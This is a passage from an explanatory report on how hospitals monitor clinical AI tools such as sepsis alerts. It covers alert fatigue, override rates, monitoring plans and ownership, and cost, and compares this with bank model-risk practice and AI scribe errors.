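The usual way of scoring by patient also favors the model. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay, but there was little time for a false alarm because the median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

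Scoring by patient still makes sense for a hospital deciding whom to put on a watch list, but scoring by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts keep arriving.

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it fires so that staff don't get repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. For the patient with four alerts, for example, the alert 10 hours before her sepsis mutes any others in the next eight hours, including her only correct one.

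This probably overstates the danger. A nurse who got the first alert might watch the patient closely for the rest of the day, but the calculation doesn't count an alert as helpful if it came more than eight hours early. The hospitals also hadn't tuned the model to their own patients, which might have improved its accuracy. Wong and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours and found that it greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

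### Where a 13% figure comes from

Mirugwe wrote in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (October 2026) that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. The essay cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024). But that study compares six scores for general deterioration at Yale New Haven Health. It doesn't test the sepsis model or report how often staff acknowledged its alerts.

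The figure seems to come from a webinar. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) summarizes a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven and a co-author of the deterioration study. According to the recap, the sepsis model fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. The 13% is one hospital system's internal count, and the recap doesn't define "acknowledged". AgileMD sells a rival product, eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted.

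The recap contrasts the 13% with eCART, for which nurses completed a screening step in over 90% of patients with high scores. But the 13% is a share of alerts, while the eCART figure is a share of patients. If a patient triggers eight sepsis alerts and a nurse acknowledges one, the acknowledgment rate is 12.5% by alert and 100% by patient.

Acknowledgment also depends on how the alert arrives. In intensive care units at Mayo, clinicians acknowledged 3% of 148 sepsis alerts in the record system and 51% of 156 simulated alerts sent by text page, according to *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*. The median response time was 274 minutes in the record system and 2 minutes by page. A low acknowledgment rate can mean that staff rejected the alerts, acted on them without clicking to acknowledge them, or never saw them.

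### What makes clinicians stop responding

Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less to alerts as the alerts become more numerous, repetitive or irrelevant. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most and whether a heavy workload adds to the problem. A hospital can suppress repeated alerts if repetition is the cause, but it may need more staff if clinicians are overworked.

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They analyzed nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and mid-2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had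 in a year made no difference.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from the day they launched, to test whether clinicians get used to an alert. Acceptance showed no pattern of decline over time. But six reminders are a small sample, and they cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

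The link between repeated reminders and low acceptance may run in both directions, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may come back at the next visit. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes something similar in a children's intensive care unit in Michigan. The sepsis alert kept returning unless the nurse completed a second form correctly, so nurses who skipped the form got more alerts.

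The evidence against workload as a cause of overrides is also weaker than it looks. Visits per year measure how much a clinician works but not how rushed the clinician is when an alert appears. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians mentioned time pressure, along with bad timing and alerts that didn't fit their role. One described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when the clinician had opened the chart for another reason.

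The number of alerts alone doesn't explain the overrides well. In the New York study, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. In the interview study, some clinicians said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Their overrides reflect a settled opinion of the tool, and sending them fewer useless alerts wouldn't by itself change it.

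Doctors also don't dismiss alerts entirely by reflex. Yoo and colleagues found that doctors at the Seoul hospital overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Senior faculty, who might need the warnings least, overrode fewer alerts (56%) than residents, who are still in training (64%). The alerts for sicker patients may have been more relevant, but that would also suggest that doctors were reading at least some of them.

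Repetition and irrelevance are the best-supported causes of overrides. They are hard to separate because a warning the doctor has already considered for a patient is usually irrelevant the second time.

### Whether a high override rate means poor oversight

Doctors who override 93% of alerts may still be paying attention to them. Park and colleagues tested this in Seoul by having a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge whether each of the 382 alerts was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

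| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 (right) | 15 (wrong) |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 (wrong) | 340 (right) |

(The reviewers couldn't judge the response in the remaining six cases, all involving irrelevant alerts.)

Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, so doctors should have overridden the other 354, or 92.7%. They overrode 92.9%, almost exactly the ideal rate, and 96% of their overrides were correct, but they still wrongly overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

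Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts because doctors often overrode them, so the share of irrelevant alerts in the whole system was probably lower. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less well on whether responses were appropriate. Reclassifying a few alerts could change the 15 out of 28 considerably, but it would not make most of the alerts relevant.

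A lower override rate can come with a larger share of inappropriate overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, a high share. But reviewers considered only 68% of 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often to be appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure and heart damage. Removing unimportant alerts leaves fewer that a doctor can safely dismiss, so each remaining override deserves more attention.

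Inappropriate overrides can seriously harm patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, includes a study that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Some difference is expected, since reviewers call an override inappropriate partly because it looks dangerous. Still, a hospital could learn more from having a pharmacist judge a sample of overrides than from tracking the total number.

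The override rate is therefore poor evidence of whether clinicians review the cases. In Houston, a doctor who carefully examined every patient the sepsis model flagged would still have dismissed most of the alerts, and so would a doctor who examined none of them. A low rate is not reassuring in itself either, because automation bias can lead clinicians to accept wrong advice.

An override rate that stays very high for months is better evidence about monitoring and governance than a single override. At Mayo, a physician who dismissed the medication alert before the pharmacist had finished was probably acting sensibly. But the alert interrupted people about 300,000 times in six months, and they dismissed it 99% of the time, which suggests that nobody was responsible for fixing it.

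### Reducing alerts without missing more patients

The simplest way to reduce alerts from a risk score is to raise the threshold. In 2021, Epic defended its first sepsis model partly by pointing out that each hospital has to balance missed cases against false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In figures from Edelson and colleagues, raising eCART's threshold from 94 to 97 would have cut the number of patients flagged from 73,761 to 46,682, a fall of 37%. It would also have missed 1,278 more of the patients who later died on the ward or moved to intensive care, 9% of those caught at the lower threshold. Whether that is safe depends on how many of those patients the nurses would have noticed without an alert.

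A more accurate model can reduce false alarms without this trade-off. In the same study of 362,926 hospital stays, eCART at the lower threshold flagged 47,710 fewer patients than Epic's Deterioration Index and caught 304 more deteriorations, though its median warning time was 22 hours instead of 31. The researchers calculated eCART's scores afterward from stored records, so the comparison doesn't show how staff would have responded. Edelson also co-founded AgileMD. NEWS, a formula that a nurse can work out by hand, had a higher positive predictive value than Epic's index too, so a hospital doesn't necessarily need a more complex model to get fewer false alarms.

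Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported a tenfold drop in false sepsis alerts and a 46% rise in identified cases with a tool from Bayesian Health, but the figures come from a press release announcing that the clinic was expanding its use of the tool. If they hold up, the clinic appears to have reduced alerts safely, since it also missed fewer patients.

Some hospitals have changed how alerts look and what staff should do in response. *Alert to Action* (2023) reports that after Ochsner Health in Louisiana redesigned its sepsis alerts, staff acted on 16.5% of them, compared with 8.4% to 12.1% of its alerts in general. Staff still took no action on about five in six of the redesigned alerts.

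Clinicians responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that they evaluated almost 90% of its alerts, more than half of them within an hour. This response rate shows that clinicians don't inevitably ignore sepsis alerts. Among the septic patients TREWS flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The quick response may not have caused the difference, because clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear and easier to treat.

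Hospitals can also send alerts to people who have the time and authority to act on them, as Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended for the isolation alert. In a randomized study, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, sent alerts from Epic's sepsis model to a team of physicians and pharmacists. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that outcomes improved and that staff found the alerts fairly unobtrusive. This is the vendor's account, and the study compared the alerts with standard care, not with a larger number of alerts. To show that reducing alerts is safe, a hospital would have to follow the patients who would have triggered only the old alerts and check whether more of them came to harm.

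## What a working monitoring plan contains

Staff at Brigham took more than three years to find the fault in the amiodarone alert, then corrected it within a day. A monitoring plan can shorten such delays by specifying in advance what staff will measure, when they will review the results, who must act on them and what that person may do.

### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

Stanford Health Care uses plans of this kind for its own AI tools. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind them, which covers system integrity, performance and impact. For system integrity, staff check whether the software runs properly. They track uptime and errors, and look for changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT that accidentally affect the tool, like the renamed blood test in the example of the invented ward. For performance, they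 check whether the outputs stay accurate as medical practice and the data change. For impact, they check whether the tool still benefits patients and clinicians.

A tool can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a sepsis model can run without errors but flag the wrong patients, or flag the right ones only after a doctor has started treating them.

A Stanford plan specifies when staff review each metric, who is responsible for acting if it changes, and what they should do. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by an AI consulting company, lists different people for each part.

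| Part | What staff check | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Uptime, delays, errors, data connections | Data and operations engineers |
| Performance | Accuracy, positive predictive value, drift | Data scientists and informaticists |
| Impact | Whether clinicians use the tool and act on it, and what follows | Business analysts and the "business owner" |

Reviews take place monthly, quarterly or yearly, and can lead to a decision to retrain, reconfigure or retire the tool.

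Stanford also examines the monitoring plan before launch. Its HEAL-AI lab interviews people with a stake in a proposed tool and recommends ways to strengthen the plan. The Data Science Executive Committee then decides whether the tool goes ahead. This is a good time to ask who will do the monitoring, because the hospital can still reject the tool.

### The plan for one tool

OwnYourAI counts 12 tools with a monitoring plan. One of them uses a language model to screen inpatients for hospice care, which focuses on comfort near the end of life. Stanford first ran it as a pilot, then expanded its use after a review of its integrity, performance and impact.

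According to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from the software vendor Censinet, clinicians at Stanford respond to an AI tool's suggestions by choosing a category such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant". If the share of "Not relevant" responses exceeds a set threshold, Stanford adjusts or retires the tool.

Clinicians' responses to a tool's flags are easy to collect, because clinicians produce them in the course of their work and nobody has to wait months for outcomes. Setting a threshold for this metric in advance also makes it harder for the tool's supporters to explain away a bad result. But the responses cover only flagged patients, so someone also has to count the flags and read the charts of some patients who weren't flagged.

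Another Stanford tool identifies patients at risk of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. OwnYourAI reports that a review found the tool's impact was below the required thresholds. Stanford changed the workflow, and more of these patients then got a diagnostic workup. A check of accuracy alone could have missed this problem. Neither company gives figures for either tool.

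Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that many health systems lack. They also found that monitoring is hard to fit into a complex organization where departments have conflicting priorities and define success differently. For example, an IT department might be satisfied with a sepsis alert that never goes down, while the nurses want fewer false alarms and the quality team wants fewer deaths. If they don't agree on a definition of success before launch, each can later judge the alert by a different measure.

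The people who built Stanford's framework also wrote the account of it. Their account is good evidence that a large academic hospital can run such a system, but not that its patients do better as a result. Other hospitals haven't shown this either. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Hospitals could test whether monitoring plans help by introducing them for some tools earlier than for others and comparing how long faults last.

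Monitoring has caught a serious decline in at least one documented case. UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, uses AI to draft doctors' notes. Wang and Wang (2026) report in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* that the accuracy of the diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a template. Staff who monitored the system with dashboards and weekly reviews noticed the fall, redesigned the template and retrained users. Employees of the vendor helped write the original report, but a vendor has little reason to invent a decline this large in its own product.

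### One owner or a team of three

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) advises British departments to make one person responsible for monitoring. That person regularly updates the clinical director, so the results reach someone with authority over the department.

A monitoring plan starts with an inventory of the software in use. Since October 2024, British regulations have required one for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionizing radiation. The inventory must include the current version and the year it was installed, which helps staff tell whether a change in results followed an update.

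The College divides monitoring into people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether it handles all the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). To check accuracy, departments should ideally compare the AI's findings with pathology results or the patient's final outcome. They can also use the radiologist's report, but this is a weaker check if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first, because automation bias can lead the radiologist to accept a wrong answer.

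The College also defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. One of the American radiologists interviewed in 2024 had wanted such a definition. Departments should report these incidents to the regulator whether or not the vendor is involved. However, the College's four steps don't specify who can switch a tool off.

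*AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes how some American organizations divide the monitoring of each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. One of its examples shows why a hospital might want more than one kind of expertise. A model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to the hospital ranked them reasonably well by risk, but an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct and learned that most were wrong.

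A trio has the same weakness as a committee if all three people are responsible for everything. It works better if the IT professional is responsible for the data feed, the data scientist for the accuracy figures, and the clinical lead for acting on both. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with a named clinical owner supported by a multidisciplinary oversight body, and argues that governance works only when someone has "both the information and authority to act". Nobody had both in the example of the invented ward, since the analyst had the information and the committee had the authority.

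A central team can measure every AI tool in the same way on behalf of many owners. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes one program that monitors AI across the whole University of California, San Francisco health system. The program developed a quick process for agreeing on metrics and first tried it on software that drafts visit notes. Even with a central team, each department still needs someone who knows how its staff use a tool, including why nurses might ignore an alert.

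### The laboratory director

American hospital laboratories already have a job like this. Federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) make a laboratory director responsible for the quality of test results. In laboratories that run more complex tests, the director must maintain a quality control program, enroll the laboratory in outside testing, and ensure that staff report results only when the test system is working properly. This last duty gives the director a reason and the authority to stop a faulty test.

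Oversight also depends on risk. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* explains that people can take a pregnancy test at home, while a test for cancer or a heart attack needs verification and monitoring everywhere it is used. Daniel Herman, who directs a hospital laboratory in Philadelphia, says this system succeeds because someone is accountable. Herman and Reece (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, propose similar rules for clinical AI, but warn that the balance between safety and innovation in laboratory regulation is fragile.

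The comparison with laboratory testing fails in several ways. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, also runs outside testing, in which many laboratories analyze the same samples and compare their results. A hospital could likewise run a fixed set of old cases through an AI model every month. This would show whether an update had changed the model's answers, but not whether its performance had drifted as the hospital's patients changed, because the old cases stay the same.

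AI errors can also be harder to spot than errors in laboratory tests. An opinion piece in The Pathologist points out that an AI can return a fluent and persuasive wrong answer, whereas a laboratory analyzer returns a number that a doctor can question or check by repeating the test. A laboratory director manages the people who run the tests, but the benefit of a sepsis alert depends on ward nurses who report to somebody else. An "AI director" would therefore need an agreement with the nurses' managers as well as control of the software.

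No such role exists under the current rules. ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, notes that CLIA does not explicitly address AI systems. ADLM wants the rules updated to cover AI services that laboratories develop themselves.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, so its advice can influence how they organize monitoring. In September 2025, it released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The guidance advises hospitals to designate one or more people with technical expertise to lead their use of AI and to identify the "responsible parties" for monitoring. It also advises them to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, use existing quality and safety structures where possible, and keep their boards informed.

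This guidance is less specific than Stanford's framework. Its monitoring section contains no numerical thresholds or review dates, and a hospital could follow it by appointing one AI lead and one monitoring committee, without naming an owner for each tool. But its advice to discuss monitoring responsibility during contract negotiations is useful, because a hospital has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs.

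The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification based on this work. The certification covers five areas, one of which includes monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It applies to hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products, so a certified hospital can still have a poor sepsis alert.

### What monitoring costs

Wang and Wang searched 15 reports on 12 hospital deployments for the costs of running AI after rollout. They found plenty of evidence of continuing work, such as correcting drafts, updating data and reviewing dashboards, but no cost estimate that another hospital could use. An earlier review they cite found that only 57% of 117 economic evaluations of AI reported operating costs. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, another 2026 review, adds that such evaluations often leave out monitoring and retraining, which can make the reported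 financial returns too high.

A hospital can roughly estimate how much staff time monitoring will take. Suppose it has 12 tools and a full review of one takes six hours. Reviewing all 12 every month would take 72 hours a month, nearly half of a full-time job. If the hospital reviews only the three riskiest tools monthly and the other nine quarterly, the average falls to 36 hours a month. It also needs time to investigate and repair any faults, and a month with a serious fault could take far longer.

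Time saved by AI isn't automatically available for monitoring. At three hospitals in Taiwan, a tool that drafts nursing handover notes saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost about $1,900 to $2,500 a month to run. But those hours are made up of minutes spread across many nurses' shifts, so a manager would have to change staffing to turn them into an analyst's time.

Monitoring can also show that a tool isn't worth keeping. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and discontinued it in February 2025 after a review found low use and overlap with other systems. Until then, the hospital paid for licenses and secure hosting, and departments had to keep the chatbot's content up to date.

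Hospitals with many tools built on language models may be able to test several together. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the capabilities that tools share, such as summarizing, instead of monitoring each tool separately. Shared monitoring could save effort where tools depend on the same model. However, it would miss problems specific to one department's workflow, and staff may use private prompts that nobody reports.

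### What a small hospital can do

A 25-bed hospital may have no data scientist and get nearly all of its models from its health record vendor. It can still list its tools, count each one's alerts every month, and test them with a made-up patient after an upgrade. These checks require access to the log and a few hours from someone comfortable with a spreadsheet.

Measuring accuracy is harder, partly because a small hospital has so few patients. As on the invented ward, a hospital would need about 150 alerts to have an even chance of noticing that the share of correct alerts had fallen from 20% to 10%. At 15 alerts a month, that would take ten months. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results would have enough in one month, but each would still have to count its own alerts, because a pooled average can hide a fault at one hospital.

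Pooling works best if hospitals record the same things. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for recording each use of a model. Researchers at UC San Diego used it for three months to log 3,766 answers from a language model that extracts information for sepsis quality reports. The model was 98.9% consistent when asked where a patient had gone after discharge, but only 90.0% consistent when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left. Staff can check consistency without knowing the right answers, though a model can be consistently wrong.

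British departments can use the Royal College of Radiologists' registry to find other hospitals with the same AI tool and compare audits. In the United States, the nonprofit ECRI has expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI and won a federal contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is still recruiting hospitals for that work.

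The vendor may offer to do the monitoring instead. It has the technical staff, and if it can see data from hundreds of hospitals, it may spot a fault before any single hospital could. But it has a financial interest in good results, and it can serve that interest without reporting anything false. Epic's second sepsis model looked far more precise in the Boston study when researchers counted patients instead of predictions. If a vendor reported only the per-patient result, the hospital would get a much better impression of the tool than its nurses have.

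A hospital that relies on its vendor for monitoring can protect itself by choosing the metrics and writing them into the contract, along with access to the raw log and notice of every update. It can also have a nurse or doctor read 20 charts a quarter, ten from patients with an alert and ten from patients who developed sepsis without one. A sample this small can't measure accuracy precisely, but it might reveal an obvious fault missing from the vendor's report.

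Outside checks don't always require the vendor's cooperation. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a way to check AI that detects brain bleeds on scans without access to the inside of the commercial product. Five independent models examine the same scan, and the less they agree with the vendor's AI, the less confidence the radiologist should have in its answer. However, the five models and the vendor's AI can all make the same mistake. Stanford HAI also suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after rollout. This would give small hospitals more help, but vendors would still have a conflict of interest.

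### An example plan for a sepsis alert

Thresholds are hard to borrow from another hospital. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of triggering an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. This index compares the share of patients in each group now with the share at the start. For each group, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new one, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of new divided by old, and adds up the results. Suppose the share of patients under 50 falls from 30% to 15%, the share aged 50 to 70 falls from 40% to 35%, and the share over 70 rises from 30% to 50%:

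(−0.15 × ln 0.50) + (−0.05 × ln 0.875) + (0.20 × ln 1.67) = 0.21

Half the patients are now over 70, yet the index is still below the threshold. A change this large would be worth investigating for a sepsis model.

A plan also needs reviews triggered by events. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance or system updates. Someone must also be able to act between committee meetings. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals to settle who has authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes between the decisions to override the tool in the moment, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back.

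The following plan is an illustration with an invented hospital, people and numbers, and no hospital has tested it. In a silent trial, the hospital's sepsis alert flagged 120 patients a month, of whom 24 developed sepsis within 12 hours. Another 16 patients a month developed sepsis without a timely alert. The limits for these counts are three standard deviations from normal, as on a control chart. The hospital set the other thresholds by judgment.

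| Who | Job and authority |
|---|---|
| Owner: Ruth Keller, sepsis lead nurse | Has eight hours a month for reviews; can pause the alert immediately on any ward |
| Deputy: Dr. Paul Odell, ward physician | Has the same authority when Keller is away; runs every fourth monthly review to stay in practice |
| Analyst: Lena Fox, IT department | Pulls the data and tests the alert; a colleague has her written instructions |
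| Night nursing supervisor | Can pause the alert if Keller and Odell don't answer within 15 minutes |
| Decision support committee | Approves permanent changes and retirement |
| Quality director | Gets an automatic notice if a review is five working days late |

| Metric | Normal | Threshold | Review date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients missing a blood test the model needs | 5% | Above 10% | Every Monday | Fox looks for a renamed test or broken data feed |
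| Patients flagged per month | 120 | Below 87 or above 153 | First Monday of the month | Fox tests the alert that day; Keller pauses it if it is flagging the wrong patients |
| Flagged patients a nurse sees within 30 minutes | 85% | Below 75% | First Monday of the month | Keller asks the nurses why and agrees on a change with their manager |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis within 12 hours | 72 of 360 per quarter | Below 14% | 15th of January, April, July and October | Keller checks whether sepsis has become rarer, then asks the vendor to retune the model |
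| Patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged in the 12 hours before | 72 of 120 per quarter | Below 47% | Same dates | Keller warns the wards and starts manual screening |
| Software upgrade or new laboratory code | None | Any | Next working day | Fox enters a test patient and checks daily counts for two weeks |
| Whether to keep the alert | Not applicable | Benefit no longer worth the nurses' time | November 1 | Keller brings the year's results to the committee, which renews or retires the alert |

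During a pause, Keller tells every affected ward that the alert is off, and nurses screen patients by hand with a standard vital-sign score. She restarts the alert after Fox has fixed the cause and run the alert silently for a week with normal counts.

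## Whether the hospital evidence applies to other organizations

The argument for applying this evidence elsewhere is that other organizations will miss failures too. Hospitals missed some for years despite having trained users, detailed logs and staff whose job is safety, and most other organizations have less of all three.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. Hospital studies show that failures can go unnoticed in well-equipped organizations, but not how often this happens. In Oregon, researchers confirmed only four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months. The argument also assumes that hospitals missed these failures for reasons that exist elsewhere, and that other organizations have no better way to notice them.

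The hospitals' problems mostly had ordinary causes. At Brigham, somebody changed a drug code without updating an alert that used it, and in Oregon, an analyst went on leave. Neither cause has much to do with medicine, and any organization whose software draws on shared data could have the same problems.

### Where hospitals have it harder and easier

AI systems are in some ways hard to monitor in hospitals. One hospital may run hundreds of alerts built with components from several companies, and the people who receive them are busy with patients. A lender with a single credit model has much less to keep track of.

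It also has more data. Suppose a lender scores 50,000 applications a month and approves 60%. By chance alone, the monthly approval rate would stay within about 0.7 percentage points of 60%, using the same three-standard-deviation limits as on a control chart. A fall to 59% would stand out, while the invented hospital ward had to lose 40% of its alerts before the chart flagged a problem. (A real lender's approval rate would vary more than this, because its applicants change from month to month.)

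In other ways, AI systems are easier to monitor in hospitals. Clinicians have a professional duty to patients, and hospitals have incident-reporting systems and undergo inspections by accreditors. A nurse can also look at the patient and judge whether an alert makes sense, whereas a loan officer may have only the application that the model has already scored.

Hospitals also learn more about their mistakes than lenders or employers do. If a sepsis model misses a patient who then develops sepsis, the patient's record will often show it. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer doesn't find out how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

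Complaints are less useful too. Users reported more than half of the 68 alert malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected, often because a wrong alert had interrupted their work. A wrong refusal doesn't interrupt anyone at the bank, and the applicant can't see the calculation behind it.

### How banks check their models

Banks have some of the most developed practices for checking models. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses and bad decisions from relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a cycle of checks in which a bank lists its models and decides how much each one matters, based on the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. The bank normally validates a model before using it, by examining the design and assumptions and comparing the outputs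 with real outcomes. It then monitors whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The central idea is "effective challenge", which means experts critically examine the model and get it changed if necessary. They need relevant knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to make others act. The analyst on the invented ward lacked that standing.

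The guidance divides the work among developers and users, validators, and internal auditors, much like the "three lines of defense", though it doesn't use that phrase. It also recommends naming the individuals responsible for each activity, including monitoring. The bank should compare the model's outputs with outcomes even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

The guidance is voluntary, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

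### A bank that found the fault and didn't fix it

Formal checks don't guarantee that a bank catches its errors. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, Wells Fargo used faulty formulas from at least 2011 to April 2018 to decide which struggling mortgage borrowers to offer easier terms. The formulas overstated attorneys' fees, so the bank turned down some borrowers who qualified.

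The bank noticed the problem in late 2013, concluded that it hadn't hurt anyone's chances, and tried to correct the fees. In March 2018 it found that the correction hadn't worked. About 3,200 mortgage accounts had wrong outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and the bank agreed to pay about $77 million in compensation. It accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The bank also took years to count the harm. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had raised its estimate of mistaken foreclosures from 400 to 545, among 870 borrowers it had wrongly refused. The later figure of 3,200 may include other kinds of harm.

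Staff at Brigham fixed the amiodarone alert as soon as they found the fault, but people at Wells Fargo knew about the fault in their software for more than four years. The bank could have tested its correction by rerunning the applications of borrowers it had wrongly refused and checking whether the software now offered them easier terms. A monitoring plan needs to include a test like this after every repair.

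The order describes another error that resembles a missing alert. From July 2013 to September 2018, the bank mistakenly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead, so it never considered them for easier terms that required no application. These borrowers had no reason to expect an offer, and so no reason to complain when none came. There were only about three such cases a month, too few to notice in a large bank's count of offers.

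Regulators had published their earlier advice on model risk by April 2011, so it was in place for nearly all of this time, but it may not have covered every formula in the bank's software. The 2026 version excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Most of the broken alerts at Brigham and in Oregon wouldn't count as models under that definition either. An organization that copies the banks' approach should therefore monitor its simple rules too.

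One bank's errors can't show whether model-risk management makes failures rarer. To find out, researchers would have to compare how long similar faults last at banks with stronger and weaker programs.

### Financial firms and public agencies

Financial firms in Britain spread accountability for AI much as American hospitals do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. According to *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 84% of the firms surveyed had a person accountable for their AI framework. Executives were accountable for uses of AI at 72% of firms, and most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. Among American hospitals, 58% named three or more bodies.

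Having one person accountable for the whole framework doesn't necessarily mean that each tool has an owner. Over half the firms also reported nine or more governance measures for AI, but a firm can have nine measures without anyone reading a monthly monitoring chart. Financial firms are probably better than average at overseeing AI, because regulators have taken an interest in their models for years. The survey provides little evidence about retailers or manufacturers, and it predates much of the growth in generative AI.

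Interviews can reveal what such surveys miss. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outside experts to assess an AI system. The experts use a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring, and ask each person whether they did their part. These interviews could distinguish between the two invented hospitals that gave identical survey answers even though only one had assigned the work.

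The researchers tried the process on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance and on one that tags documents at a large company. They report that it was usable in both places and revealed problems specific to each system. But this was an early test by the people who designed the process, and they say larger and longer studies are needed. The test also wasn't designed to measure how often officials correct a bad recommendation.

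An agency that allocates housing would share some of the lender's difficulties. An official can question a strange case near the top of a list but may never notice a family that the tool wrongly ranks low. The agency would need to check a sample of low-ranked families, just as a hospital has to read the charts of patients who had no alert.

### What changes when the output is prose

Generative AI differs more from hospital alerts than a credit model does. The user of an alert system accepts or dismisses one suggestion at a time, while a language model may produce a page of text in which one sentence is wrong. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, are a good test because hospitals already use them widely and a clinician is supposed to check every draft.

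In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-language clinic report that their AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care. Any reader would notice that mistake. A more dangerous draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a heart patient had talked about past cancer treatment. That line looks normal in a medical record, and only someone who knew what the cardiologist had advised could tell it was wrong. The clinic still found the tool useful and reported about 30% less documentation time per visit.

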